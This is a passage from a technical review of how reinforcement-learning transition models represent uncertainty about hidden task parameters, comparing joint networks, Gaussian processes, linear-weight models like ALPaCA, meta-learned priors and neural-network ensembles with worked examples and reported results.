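Here $w_b$ holds the hidden parameters of task $b$, and $\epsilon$ is noise. In a two-dimensional navigation world, the network receives eleven numbers: two for the position, four for which of the four moves the agent makes, and five for $w_b$. The hidden units mix all of these, so the effect of $w_b$ can change with the state. The five numbers only have to distinguish the tasks well enough for prediction, so they needn't correspond to physical quantities such as mass.

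When the agent meets a new task, it already has a network trained on earlier ones. The Killian and colleagues algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a value of $w_b$ from the prior.
2. Run one exploratory episode in the new task and store its transitions.
3. Hold the distribution over network weights fixed, and adjust $w_b$ by gradient descent so that the predictions fit the stored transitions.
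4. Hold $w_b$ fixed and adjust the distribution over network weights in the same way. Alternate between steps 3 and 4 in small updates.
5. Simulate many episodes with the model (500 after the first real one) and train a policy on them.
6. Act with that policy, and return to step 3 if the model proves inaccurate.

Keeping the updates in steps 3 and 4 small is important. Killian and colleagues found that if they updated the network too aggressively, its predictions stopped depending on $w_b$, which left a pooled model that treats all tasks as one. If they updated $w_b$ too aggressively, the predictions stopped depending on the state.

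### The red and blue tasks

The threefold rise in variance comes from the navigation world, a square four units wide. The agent starts near the lower left corner and has to reach a goal region. A wall blocks the goal from the left in one task and from below in the other, so the agent travels through different parts of the square in each task.

Let $d$ be the distance from the centre of the starting area. In the red task, a move east shifts the agent east by $0.3-0.069d$, because a headwind grows with distance. In the blue task, the same move shifts it 0.3 to the west and $0.069d$ to the north. When the model used the hidden parameters inferred for the red task, its prediction for this move had three times the variance in the region the agent had explored only in the blue task, even though it had been there many times.

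The rise in variance could reflect uncertainty about which task this is or about what the red task does in that region. The equations support the second explanation. The true results of moving east differ between the tasks by 0.6 at the start and by only about 0.43 in the far corner, so uncertainty about the task should matter most near the start. The prediction also used hidden parameters already inferred for red. The extra variance probably comes from the network itself, since the recordings contain no examples of red dynamics in blue territory, and networks that fit all the recordings can still make different predictions there. Some of it could also come from the random input the network uses to model noise, because the experiment reports only the total variance.

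The direction of this result is more informative than the factor of three, because how far predictions spread away from the data depends partly on choices such as the prior variance of the network's weights. The network worked best when that variance started very small and grew during training. The earlier GP version provides some support from a different kind of model. Killian and colleagues placed a test point in the upper left of a similar world, and the GP was more uncertain about it under the red hidden parameters than under the blue ones.

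### Navigation, a pendulum and HIV

Killian and colleagues tested whether the joint network helps an agent learn by comparing it with four baselines. The first learned a policy directly from experience, without a transition model. The second trained a BNN from scratch on only the new task. The third trained a single BNN on all tasks together, without any input to distinguish them. The fourth gave each task its own weights but used them only to combine the network's outputs linearly, so they could not interact with the state inside the network. This baseline imitates the original HiP-MDP with a neural network in place of its GPs, which makes it a fairly clean test of whether the interaction matters.

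The models that used earlier tasks had 500 episodes from each of two navigation tasks, eight pendulum tasks or five HIV patients. In the navigation world, the joint model gave a better policy than all four baselines after one exploratory episode. The linear version also adapted quickly, but its policy was less consistent. The agent without a transition model made no progress in its first ten episodes.

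The pendulum in the acrobot task has two links and a motor only at the joint between them. The agent must swing the free end above a set height. The masses and lengths of the links vary between tasks, and a policy that works for one pendulum generally does poorly on another. With the joint model, the agent learned an optimal policy after one episode, while the other model-based methods needed two.

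In the HIV simulation, six blood markers describe the patient, and every five days during a 1,000-day treatment the agent chooses one of two drug types, both or neither. Twenty-two hidden parameters determine how the virus and the immune system behave, and the model again compresses them into five numbers. The methods differed most in this simulation. One episode was too little to train a useful model from scratch. The pooled model did better, the linear version did better still, and the joint model learned the best policy, again after one episode.

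These gains are mainly in learning speed, since every method eventually learned a good policy in longer runs on acrobot and HIV. Speed still matters for HIV, where each extra episode would mean another 1,000 days of poor treatment for a patient. The scores also measure reward, not uncertainty. In separate prediction tests, the joint model was more reliably accurate than the linear one, which could explain its better policies even if its variances were poor.

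Killian and colleagues compared computing times by giving a GP the same eleven inputs as the BNN and running both models through 300 navigation episodes. The BNN took just over 8 hours and the GP nearly 70. They acknowledged that some GP approximations need less computation, but preferred a network because it also handles correlated outputs and noise that varies with the state.

### Why a best guess of the task is not enough

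For example, two equally likely tasks might behave identically in region A, while in region B the same action moves the agent by +1 in one task and by −1 in the other. Suppose the model has learned the dynamics of both tasks perfectly, and the agent has so far collected data only in A. Those data fit both tasks equally well, so each task still has probability one half. The expected movement in B is therefore 0, and its variance is $\tfrac12(1)^2+\tfrac12(-1)^2=1$.

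A model that keeps only its best guess of the hidden parameters has an epistemic variance of 0. If that guess is the first task, the model predicts +1 and is wrong by 2 half the time. If the guess is a value halfway between the tasks, the model might predict 0, which neither task produces. As with Young's hidden bit, only a measurement in the right place reduces the uncertainty. With a noise variance of 1, one observed movement of +1 in B raises the probability of the first task to 0.88 and lowers the epistemic variance to 0.42.

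The red and blue example and the two-region example involve different kinds of ignorance, and a joint model should include both. By the law of total variance, the epistemic variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(f)=\mathbb E_w\big[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid w)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_w\big(\mathbb E[f\mid w]\big)$$

The first term is uncertainty about the shared function when the task is known. It is large for red dynamics in blue territory. The second term is uncertainty about which task this is, and it accounts for the whole variance of 1 in region B.

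The published algorithm leaves out the second term, even though the 2017 equation gives $w_b$ a Gaussian distribution. It draws one $w_b$, adjusts it by gradient descent, and passes the same vector to the network at every simulated step. In the two-region world, the task uncertainty would therefore be 0. The distribution over network weights might still produce some variance in B, but nothing ensures that this variance is close to 1. The name "joint uncertainty", which Killian and colleagues use for their approach, therefore describes their model better than their algorithm.

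*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that still encodes a task's history as a single code. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that this code is nearly as informative as the task's true identity at every state and action. A code computed from a history in region A can't meet that condition in region B.

Even small failures of the assumption can greatly loosen the paper's bound on the error in a policy's predicted return. The bound includes the term $\gamma R_{\max}\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the error that the code causes in the transition forecast, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 adds 99 to the bound, although no policy can have a return above 100.

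### A Gaussian process that infers the task

Sæmundsson and colleagues built a joint model that keeps a distribution over the hidden parameters, using a GP whose inputs are the state, the action and a task variable $h$ with a standard Gaussian prior. Variational inference gives a Gaussian posterior over $h$ for each task, which the model updates after every step the agent takes. The model averages its predictions over this posterior, so the predictive variance includes both the GP's variance for a given $h$ and the variation in its mean prediction across values of $h$. The GP summarises its data with a small set of representative inputs, so training time grows linearly with the amount of data rather than cubically.

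The first experiment tested prediction on a simulated cart with a swinging pole. The training data contained ten seconds of motion for each of six combinations of pole mass and length. For each of fourteen new combinations, the model observed one second of motion, then predicted the next nine seconds one step at a time while continuing to update $h$. The two baselines were GPs without a task variable, one exact and one using representative inputs. Both were inaccurate and overconfident. The joint model had lower errors and gave the true outcomes a higher probability, but because more accurate mean predictions also raise that probability, the improvement can't be attributed to its variances alone.

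The inferred values of $h$ were ordered by pole length along one direction and by mass along another, although the model received neither quantity. Its uncertainty about $h$ was also smaller for poles similar to those in the training data, as it should be, but a plot of $h$ can't show whether the uncertainty is the right size.

The second experiment measured how much experience an agent needs to solve a new task by planning with each model. After training on six tasks, the agent faced four new ones in three-second episodes. Sæmundsson and colleagues repeated this with 20 random starting points and also tested a double pendulum.

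| Model | Cart-pole, time to solve a new task | Double pendulum, time to solve a new task | Cart-pole, success at first attempt | Double pendulum, success at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint GP | 8.1 s | 10.2 s | 35% | 43% |
| One GP for all tasks, no task variable | 20.8 s | 13.7 s | 38% | 36% |
| Separate GP for each task | 17.5 s | 25.9 s | 8% | 7% |

The joint GP did about as well as the pooled GP on the first attempt and better on later ones, especially on the cart-pole. The pooled GP stopped improving there, which Sæmundsson and colleagues say is because it could not account for the same action having different effects in different tasks. The joint GP needed 4.3 attempts on the hardest cart-pole task, which had a heavier and shorter pole than any in training, compared with an average of 2.7. Inferring the task therefore helps less when the task lies outside the range of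 earlier ones.

Another, less visible flaw is that the method's variational posterior treats the task variable and the shared function as independent, although data can make them strongly dependent. Suppose a new arm accelerates more slowly than expected, which could be due to its load or an error in the shared model. Let these two effects be $u$ and $v$, each with a prior variance of 1, and suppose one measurement gives their sum with a noise variance of 0.01. If the motion at full stretch depends on their difference, the correct variance there is still 2, as it was before the measurement, but the standard variational approximation with independent $u$ and $v$ gives 0.02. The error is probably much smaller in the cart-pole experiments, where data from several tasks constrain the shared function, but it could be serious when the model has seen only two or three tasks.

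### When the recordings hide the effect of the task

A distribution over $w$ is of little use if the model has not learned how $w$ affects the next state. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir et al., 2026) measures how much the hidden task parameters add to a prediction that already uses the state and action. Its measure, predictive headroom, is the conditional mutual information $I(w;s'\mid s,a)$. This is the average gain in the log probability of the next state when an ideal predictor is given $w$ as well as $s$ and $a$.

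In one of their simulations, an agent moves at random on a small grid while a hidden wind pushes it. Knowing the wind provided an average of 0.871 nats of information (a unit based on natural logarithms) when all positions and winds were weighted equally. Restricting the average to positions the agent visited lowered this to 0.620, and accounting for which winds were likely at each position lowered it further to 0.077. The wind had blown the agent to one side, so the agent's position already indicated which wind was blowing.

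A second simulation also had low headroom, but because its tasks really were similar, as in region A. Actions failed with a hidden probability, and knowing that probability gave a gain of only about 0.06 nats under any of the three comparisons. A small gain from modelling the task can therefore mean either that the tasks barely differ or that the state already identifies them. This matters when researchers compare contextual world models, such as those from 2024 and 2025 that Smirnov and colleagues cite, with models that receive no task information.

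When the state identifies the task, a model can predict almost perfectly while ignoring $w$. The red and blue recordings are much like this. A network could learn that a move east goes west in one part of the square, without learning that this is true only of blue tasks. It would then be confidently wrong about a red task that entered that part. The threefold variance suggests that Killian and colleagues' network partly avoided this, and their small alternating updates may be part of the reason. The same shortcut might explain why the GPs without a task variable were overconfident on new poles, if each training pole had followed its own path through the states.

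One remedy is to break the link between state and task when collecting data. Moving the agent to a random position and direction every two steps raised the headroom in the wind simulation from 0.078 to 0.723. Partial resets may not be enough. In a simulation of a mass pulled towards one of four hidden corners, resetting its position every ten steps raised the headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143, because the velocity still indicated the corner. Resetting the velocity too raised it to 0.473. These figures come from random actions, and a trained policy would visit different states. Patients cannot be reset this way, so a model of their treatment may have to rely more on prior knowledge of how their physiologies differ.

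### Planning with several candidate tasks

A planner can use uncertainty about the task by simulating several candidate tasks. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) combines an ensemble of five networks with a Gaussian posterior over hidden parameters that affect both the dynamics and the reward. The planner simulates many copies of the agent, called particles, and draws separate hidden parameter values for each. In region B, about half of the particles would move by +1 and half by −1.

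A particle needs to keep the same hidden parameters throughout a rollout. Redrawing them at every step would repeat PILCO's flaw of treating a lasting error as independent noise, so the variance after ten steps in region B would be 10 instead of 100.

Perez and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot with one disabled leg and a hidden target direction. They trained it on 12 of the 28 combinations of leg and direction. On new combinations, it earned more reward than PEARL, a leading method without a transition model, even when PEARL had much more training data. An ensemble without hidden parameters did worse than separate models for each task. This is good evidence for representing the task. However, the experiment didn't compare the full posterior with a single best guess, so it doesn't show how much the uncertainty contributed.

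*PLUME* (Kumar, Iba and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a harder task, modelling robot hands whose behaviour depends on hidden properties such as friction and the shape of an object. The model represents its belief about these properties as a set of candidate codes and updates them as the hand moves, without retraining the network. Kumar and colleagues block the connections between candidates so that they can't influence one another during an update. Otherwise, the candidates could all collapse to the same value, which would reduce the belief to a single best guess.

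In simulation, the robot turned a screwdriver without dropping it or letting it slip off the screw in 81.3% of 150 trials, against 70.7% for the best baseline. On a real hand, it succeeded in 28 of 30 trials and the baseline in 26, too small a difference to draw a firm conclusion from. It also lifted buckets in 71.3% of trials, while no baseline exceeded 5.3%. The baselines didn't plan with a model as PLUME does, so the gains can't all be attributed to the belief. Training also requires the true values of the hidden properties, which are available in a simulator but often unknown for real objects.

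Hidden conditions can also change during a task, as when the wind shifts while a robot runs. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a planner that samples the current condition from a learned distribution and updates it as the task proceeds. On a simulated running robot in wind that changed at every step, this planner scored −73.5 on average, compared with −105.6 for an earlier planner that also inferred hidden conditions (higher is better).

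Feng and colleagues also prove that four consecutive observations can be enough to recover the distribution over the hidden condition, up to a relabelling of its values. The proof assumes that different conditions produce distinguishable changes in the observed transitions. This assumption fails for an agent that stays in region A, however long it watches. Its uncertainty about region B should stay at 1 until it visits B or another place where the two tasks have different transitions.

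## The case for a few linear task weights

The joint model allows a load to change the dynamics in any way that a network can express. The original HiP-MDP is much stricter, because its tasks can differ only in the weights that combine a few shared functions of the state. If tasks do differ only in this way, an agent that has learned a task's weights in one region can predict that task's dynamics everywhere, so its uncertainty should stay low even where it has never been.

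In *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris write the change in dimension $d$ of the state, after action $a$ in task $b$, as

$$s'_d-s_d=\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{kad}\,w_{kb}\,f_{kad}(s)+\epsilon$$

Each $f_{kad}$ is a function of the state with a GP prior, and $w_{kb}$ is the weight of factor $k$ in task $b$. The switch $z_{kad}$ is 1 if factor $k$ matters for action $a$ and dimension $d$, and 0 otherwise. The first factor has a weight of 1 in every task, so it describes the average dynamics and the other factors describe departures from that average. The method infers the number of factors from the data, under a prior that favours a few widely used ones.

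Once the functions are known, the weights enter the equation linearly, so their posterior is exactly Gaussian. The agent can update it after each new transition with a little matrix arithmetic, and needs no gradient descent to identify its task.

The first experiment used a cart with a pole on top. After training on seven combinations of pole mass and length, the model received 50 transitions from each test combination and predicted 50 others. Its mean squared error for the pole's angular velocity was $2.5\times10^{-6}$. A single GP for all tasks had an error of $1.5\times10^{-5}$, whether or not it also received the 50 new transitions, and a GP trained on those 50 alone had an error of $3.7\times10^{-5}$. Changes in the positions of the cart and pole depend only on their velocities, not on the task, and in all five runs the model learned to predict these changes with the average function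 alone.

In the second experiment, on the acrobot, the agent came close to optimal performance by its fifth episode, while an agent that began with an average model took fifteen. But these results provide little evidence about uncertainty, because the method uses only the mean of each function while the agent is acting, and the planner uses only the mean of the weights. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris note that including the functions' variance would be mathematically simple but would need more computation.

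Killian and colleagues' objection, that every task had to visit the same states and actions in training, applies to how this method fits its functions. The method first chooses a set of support points (750 for the cart and pole). A separate GP for each task then estimates what that task would do at every support point, and the method fits the functions and weights to these estimates. Far from its data, each GP's mean prediction is zero. If a task never went near a support point, the method therefore treats zero movement there as if it had been measured. Later methods avoid this step by training directly on recorded transitions.

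### What a known profile is worth

Suppose the effect of a wind grows in proportion to the distance $x$ from the start, so $f(x)=wx$, where the strength $w$ differs between tasks. Let $w$ have prior mean 0 and prior variance 1, and let each reading have noise variance 0.01. Before any readings, the variance of the effect at distance 2 is $2^2\times1=4$.

One reading at distance 1 raises the precision of $w$ (the inverse of its variance) from 1 to $1 + 1/0.01 = 101$. The variance of $w$ falls to $1/101$, and the variance of the effect at distance 2 falls from 4 to $4/101$, or about 0.04. The agent has removed 99% of the variance at a place it has never visited. A squared-exponential GP with a length scale of 1 would have removed only slightly more than a third.

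The low variance at distance 2 is correct here. A model that stayed uncertain there might lead the agent to measure something it already knows, or cut off an accurate rollout. Readings add more precision where the wind acts more strongly. A reading at distance 2 would add four times as much as one at distance 1, and readings at distance 0 would add none.

Arcari, Carron and Zeilinger (2020), in *Meta Learning MPC using Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Process Approximations*, study a car on a hill whose dynamics have almost the same form. At each step of length $T$, the slope changes the car's velocity by $-T\theta\cos(3p)$, where $p$ is the car's position and $\theta$ is the hill's steepness. Each task has its own $\theta$, so one function with one weight covers them all. The steepness ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 in the training tasks and reaches 1.3 in the test tasks. Because the cosine has the same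 shape on every hill, the model needs no new function even when the weight is more than twice as large as any in training, whereas a joint network would have to extrapolate to inputs it had never received.

### When the profile is wrong

Now suppose that the wind grows only up to distance 1 and is constant beyond it. In a task of strength 1, the effect at distance 2 is then still 1. After one reading of exactly 1 at distance 1, the model predicts 1.98 at distance 2 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so it is wrong by about five standard deviations. More such readings make this worse. After 100 of them, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the prediction is wrong by about 50 standard deviations.

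The model would do better if it stayed uncertain about the profile as well as the strength. Suppose the training tasks leave the profile at distance 2 with a mean $\bar f$ of 2 and a standard deviation $\sigma_f$ of 0.5, independent of the strength. After the first reading, the strength has a mean $\bar w$ of 0.99 and a variance $\sigma_w^2$ of 0.0099. The variance of their product is

$$\bar w^2\sigma_f^2+\bar f^2\sigma_w^2+\sigma_w^2\sigma_f^2\approx0.245+0.040+0.002=0.287$$

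The standard deviation is now 0.54, so the same error is less than two standard deviations. Further readings at distance 1 would shrink the second and third terms but not the first, which is uncertainty about the shared function. The 2013 method drops this first term when it uses only the functions' means.

A few functions may also not be enough to represent every task. The gravitational torque from a load is proportional to its mass, which suits a linear model, but the arm's acceleration is not. In suitable units, an arm with an inertia of 1 that holds a mass $m$ at a reach $r$ responds to a torque $u$ with an acceleration of $u/(1+mr^2)$. The curve of acceleration against reach has a different shape for each mass, and no finite set of functions can reproduce all of these curves exactly through weighted sums. Enough functions can come close over a limited range of masses, but the remaining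 error does not appear in the variance. This may be one reason the joint network learned better policies than its linear counterpart, especially for simulated HIV patients.

### ALPaCA

Engineers rarely know the right functions in advance. Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*, learn them from earlier tasks with a neural network. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model uses earlier tasks to learn how to learn a new one quickly. Their algorithm, ALPaCA, treats the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as features $\phi(x)$, where $x$ is the state and action. Each task has its own weights on these features. For a single output with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive variance after $t$ observations is

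$$\sigma^2\big(1+\phi(x)^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}\phi(x)\big),\qquad \Lambda_t=\Lambda_0+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$$

The 1 accounts for noise, and the other term accounts for uncertainty about the task's weights. The matrix $\Lambda_0$ sets how certain the model is about the weights before it has any data from the new task. With $\phi(x)=x$ and $\Lambda_0=0.01$, the formula gives the 0.04 from the wind example plus 0.01 for noise.

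Training mimics how the model will be used later. ALPaCA picks one of the earlier tasks and a random number of its data points, computes the posterior over the weights from those points, and predicts the next one. It scores the prediction by the log probability of the true outcome. Gradient descent then adjusts the network, the prior mean of the weights and $\Lambda_0$ together, so the features predict well after a Bayesian update, not just on average. On a new task, only the last layer changes, and computing time grows linearly with the amount of data. ALPaCA outperformed standard GPs and leading meta-learning methods on simple curves, simulated robots and human lane changes.

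The formula has no term for uncertainty about the features. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that a fully Bayesian method would also infer the rest of the network, but they treat the features as exactly known. So if the learned profile is wrong beyond distance 1, ALPaCA makes the same confident error as the simple wind model.

This is most likely in regions that only some tasks have visited. *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (2019) points out that ALPaCA assumes the distribution of inputs does not depend on the task. That assumption clearly fails in the red and blue navigation tasks. ALPaCA's training also scores each task's forecasts only at points recorded in that task, so it does not penalize a confident mistake about red dynamics in a region that only the blue task visited.

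### Exploring safely with an unknown payload

If the features are right, having few weights makes strong guarantees possible. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma et al., 2020) uses ALPaCA for a robot that must carry an unknown payload to a goal without hitting obstacles or exceeding its speed limits.

The planner keeps a set of weights that should contain the true ones, and looks for a route that is safe for every member of the set. If it finds none, the robot makes an exploratory manoeuvre that gathers information about the weights and ends in a region known to be safe. The planner then updates the set and searches again. Each simulated route keeps the same weights from start to finish, which avoids PILCO's assumption of independent errors.

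Lew and colleagues prove that the robot satisfies all its constraints at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, however long the job takes. It also reaches the goal, provided that the planner eventually finds a safe route. Apart from bounded noise, the proof makes three main assumptions:

1. The robot starts in a region where a known controller can keep it safe with any payload.
2. For every payload, some choice of weights reproduces the true dynamics exactly, at all permitted states and controls.
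3. The learned prior is wide enough to contain the true weights with high probability.

The second assumption rules out the wind with the wrong profile. Lew and colleagues suggest checking the second and third assumptions on held-out data, but this can test the features only in the regions the data cover.

The experiment used 250 simulations of a floating robot moving in two dimensions, with payloads that varied its total mass from 25 to 60 kilograms and shifted its centre of mass by up to 7.5 centimetres in each direction. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal without breaking any constraint.

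| Planner | Success, low noise | Success, high noise | Average number of exploratory manoeuvres, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features, $\delta=0.1$ | 93.2% | 90.0% | 2.4 |
| Learned features, $\delta=0.5$ | 93.2% | 82.8% | 2.0 |
| Learned features, mean weights only | 19.6% | 37.2% | 0 |
| Random features, $\delta=0.1$ | 59.6% | 54.4% | 1.0 |

The planner with $\delta=0.1$ met its 90% target at both noise levels, but only just when the noise was high. Planning that ignored uncertainty about the weights failed badly. The model with random features, which were the wrong functions for the task, failed in almost half of the runs, even though it used the same kind of linear update and Lew and colleagues had adjusted its prior to meet the third assumption. They attribute this to large violations of the second assumption. The model also stopped exploring after one manoeuvre, so it appears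 to have judged unsafe routes to be safe.

The simulated robot suits a linear model unusually well. Its accelerations are weighted sums of four quantities: the thrust in each direction, the torque and the square of the turning rate. The payload changes only the weights. Lew and colleagues also simulated a three-link arm, whose accelerations have a more complicated form. Both a light and a heavy version of the arm reached the goal safely, but two demonstrations are too few to test a guarantee of 90%.

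On a real 16-kilogram robot that glides over a granite table, the first manoeuvre used almost no thrust and revealed the table's slight tilt. Two stronger manoeuvres revealed the robot's mass and inertia, and it then reached the goal safely. In some other runs, noisy measurements and differences from the simulator led to badly wrong weights. The planner then found no route to the goal, and the robot kept exploring inside its safe region.

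### Priors from too few tasks

Lew and colleagues could generate as many training tasks as they liked in a simulator, but a hospital or robot laboratory may have only a handful, and a prior learned from so few can be much too narrow. Suppose three training tasks have wind strengths of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The maximum-likelihood prior then has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 0.0067. If a new task has a strength of 2, one reading of 2 at distance 1 moves the estimate only to 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the true strength is more than nine standard deviations away. With a prior variance of 1, the estimate would have been 1.99.

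PACOH, a method that Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *PACOH*, derive from bounds on the error in new tasks, is designed to prevent this. It places a hyper-prior, which is a probability distribution over possible priors, on what the model can learn from the training tasks. With $n$ tasks of $m$ data points each and the usual settings, PACOH scores a candidate prior $P$ by

$$\ln \mathcal{P}(P)+\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(S_i\mid P)$$

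where $\mathcal{P}$ is the hyper-prior and $S_i$ is the data from task $i$. Dividing by $m+1$ means that each task counts for roughly as much as one data point, however many recordings it contains. A thousand more recordings from the same five patients would therefore hardly loosen the hyper-prior's hold, but data from a hundred new patients would.

Rothfuss and colleagues measured the calibration error of the models' intervals on new tasks from five families. Lower is better.

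| Family of tasks | Standard GP | GP, learned prior without hyper-prior | PACOH with a GP | PACOH with a BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 0.087 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Calibrations of a free-electron laser | 0.135 | 0.096 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| Patients' coma scores | 0.268 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.267 |
| Patients' red blood cell levels | 0.277 | 0.305 | 0.296 | 0.302 |
| Temperature sensors in a building | 0.119 | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.067 |

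In three of the five families, learning a prior without a hyper-prior gave worse calibration than learning no prior. PACOH helped a lot with the laser and the sensors, where the tasks are very similar. It made little difference for the patients, and the standard GP was best calibrated on their blood measurements. In a separate test on synthetic functions, the GP whose prior was learned without a hyper-prior did noticeably worse on new tasks than on its training tasks, mainly when it had fewer than 100 training tasks. PACOH had almost no such gap.

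These scores are averages over the test data and don't show whether the model becomes uncertain in regions that no training task explored. PACOH's hyper-prior is a Gaussian over the parameters of the prior, such as the weights of a network, so it shares the weakness of ordinary priors on weights. A successor to PACOH, also led by Rothfuss, puts the hyper-prior on functions instead. It compares the learned prior with a chosen GP at a sample of inputs, including some where the training tasks have no data, and penalises the difference. As with function-space priors for a single task, someone must choose which inputs to sample.

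More training tasks don't help if the model has the wrong form. Yuan and Doan (2024), in *Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification*, learned a GP prior by maximum likelihood from 2,000 training functions that mixed slow and fast waves with a trend. They deliberately chose a kernel that could not describe that mixture. The model's 90% intervals contained the true value only 63% of the time before it had any data from a new function, and 71% after 20 observations.

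Their remedy, Trust-Bayes, also requires intervals to reach the desired coverage on the training tasks, with a safety margin because the number of tasks is limited. Coverage rose above 99% both before and after the observations. This is safer, but intervals meant to cover 90% are now too wide, so a cautious planner may refuse safe routes.

Because of its safety margin, the bound that Yuan and Doan prove needs at least about 440 tasks to certify 90% coverage with 100 test points per task. With 50 tasks, it certifies at most about 73%, even if every interval in training contains the true value. The bound also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it guarantees nothing about a region that the training tasks avoided.

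A model can also check whether a new task resembles the old ones. *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning* (Park, Almecija and colleagues, 2026) extends ALPaCA from the last layer to the whole network. Its method, LUMA, approximates the network's output as a linear function of small changes in all the weights, which makes exact Bayesian regression possible. LUMA flags a task as unfamiliar if the task's first few data points are improbable under the learned prior.

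Park and colleagues trained LUMA on sine waves and straight lines, and tested whether it could recognise quadratic curves as unfamiliar from five points. It scored 0.994 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A conditional neural process, which compresses the data points into a single code, scored 0.509. The test used only simple curves. To recognise a new task, a transition model also needs data from a place where that task is different. If the wind's profile changes only beyond distance 1, five readings at distance 1 will look ordinary, and the forecast for distance 2 will be wrong by eleven standard deviations.

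## The case for ensembles of neural networks

ALPaCA's variance doesn't include uncertainty about its learned features. An ensemble includes some of that uncertainty because engineers train the whole network several times, each time from a different random start, and compare the predictions. They don't have to choose a kernel or approximate a posterior over weights, and an ensemble of five takes only about five times as much compute as a single network.

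### How a probabilistic ensemble works

In the design that most transition models use, the probabilistic ensemble, each member $e$ predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state, with a mean $\mu_e$ and a noise variance $\sigma_e^2$ that both depend on the state and action. For one dimension of the state, training minimises the sum over recorded transitions of

$$\frac{(s'-\mu_e)^2}{\sigma_e^2}+\ln\sigma_e^2$$

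The first term penalises errors, but less heavily where the network predicts more noise. The second term keeps the network from predicting high noise everywhere. For a given error, the sum is smallest when $\sigma_e^2$ equals the squared error, so the network learns a variance that matches its typical squared error on the training data.

Each ensemble member starts with its own random weights and often trains on its own version of the data. The bootstrap creates each version by drawing $N$ transitions with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones. Each version leaves out about 37% of the recorded transitions and repeats some of the others.

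The ensemble's forecast is an equal mixture of its $E$ members' Gaussians. If $\bar\mu$ is the average of their means, the variance of the mixture is

$$\operatorname{Var}(s')=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sigma_e^2+\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2$$

This is the law of total variance with the members as the candidate models. The first term is the noise and the second is the ensemble disagreement.

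Suppose five ensemble members predict means of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Their disagreement, measured as the variance of these means, is 0.004. At another state they predict 0.2, 1.8, 1.0, −0.5 and 2.5, which also average 1.0, but the disagreement is about 1.16. If every member predicts a noise variance of 0.04, the total variance is 0.044 at the first state and about 1.20 at the second.

Suppose the true next state is 3.0 in both cases. The error of 2 is about 1.8 standard deviations at the second state, which is unremarkable, but 9.5 standard deviations at the first. All five members make almost the same error at the first state, and disagreement can't reveal an error that the members share. Shared errors are quite possible because the members have the same architecture and training procedure, and nearly the same data.

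Five members also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their predictions were independent draws from a Gaussian with a variance of 1, the disagreement would average 0.8 and would fall below 0.15 about one time in twenty. A policy search that avoids disagreement will tend to favour places where the members agree by chance.

### Why members should differ away from the data

Training pushes the networks in an ensemble towards similar predictions where there are data, but not elsewhere, so their random initial weights and resampled data can lead them to different predictions there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, taken from two separate ranges of inputs. Two networks trained on resampled points made similar predictions inside those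 ranges and tended to differ far from them.

This behaviour is not guaranteed. Suppose the wind's effect at distance $x$ is $wx$ and the agent has one reading, at distance 1. Every resampled dataset contains that same reading, so every member that fits it exactly learns the same $w$, and the disagreement at distance 2 is 0. The Bayesian calculation for the same reading left a variance of 0.04. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a more extreme example. If an agent has never received a reward, each resampled dataset contains only zero rewards, and every member may learn to predict zero in every state, including those the agent has never visited.

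Their remedy is to give each member $k$ a second network, $p_k$, with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum $f_k(x)+p_k(x)$, and training adjusts only $f_k$. At the recorded inputs, $f_k$ has to offset $p_k$ so that the sum fits the data. Elsewhere there are no data to fit, so much of the difference between the members' random networks remains in their predictions.

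For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure produces exact draws from the Bayesian posterior if each member also gets freshly perturbed observations and a suitable penalty on its trained weights. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks. In the wind example, each member draws a prior strength $\tilde w$ with a variance of 1 and adds noise with a variance of 0.01 to the reading, giving $\tilde y$. The penalised fit then gives a strength of $(0.01\,\tilde w+\tilde y)/1.01$. This strength has a variance of $1/101$ across members, so the variance at distance 2 is again 0.04.

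Osband and colleagues tested the method on networks that predict returns, not next states. In one test, an agent falls down a grid of $N$ rows and earns a reward only if it moves right at every step, with a small penalty for each move right. An agent that explores at random needs about $2^N$ episodes to learn this. On grids of up to 60 rows, only the ensemble with fixed random functions scaled to the large ones. Its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. An ensemble that instead pulled each member's weights towards their random starting values did much worse. Osband and colleagues suggest that a prior works better on a network's few outputs than on its many weights, which is also the argument for function-space priors.

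These experiments show that the added disagreement leads an agent to explore, but they don't show that the amount of disagreement is right. An engineer has to choose the scale of the random functions, just as they would choose the prior variance of a GP.

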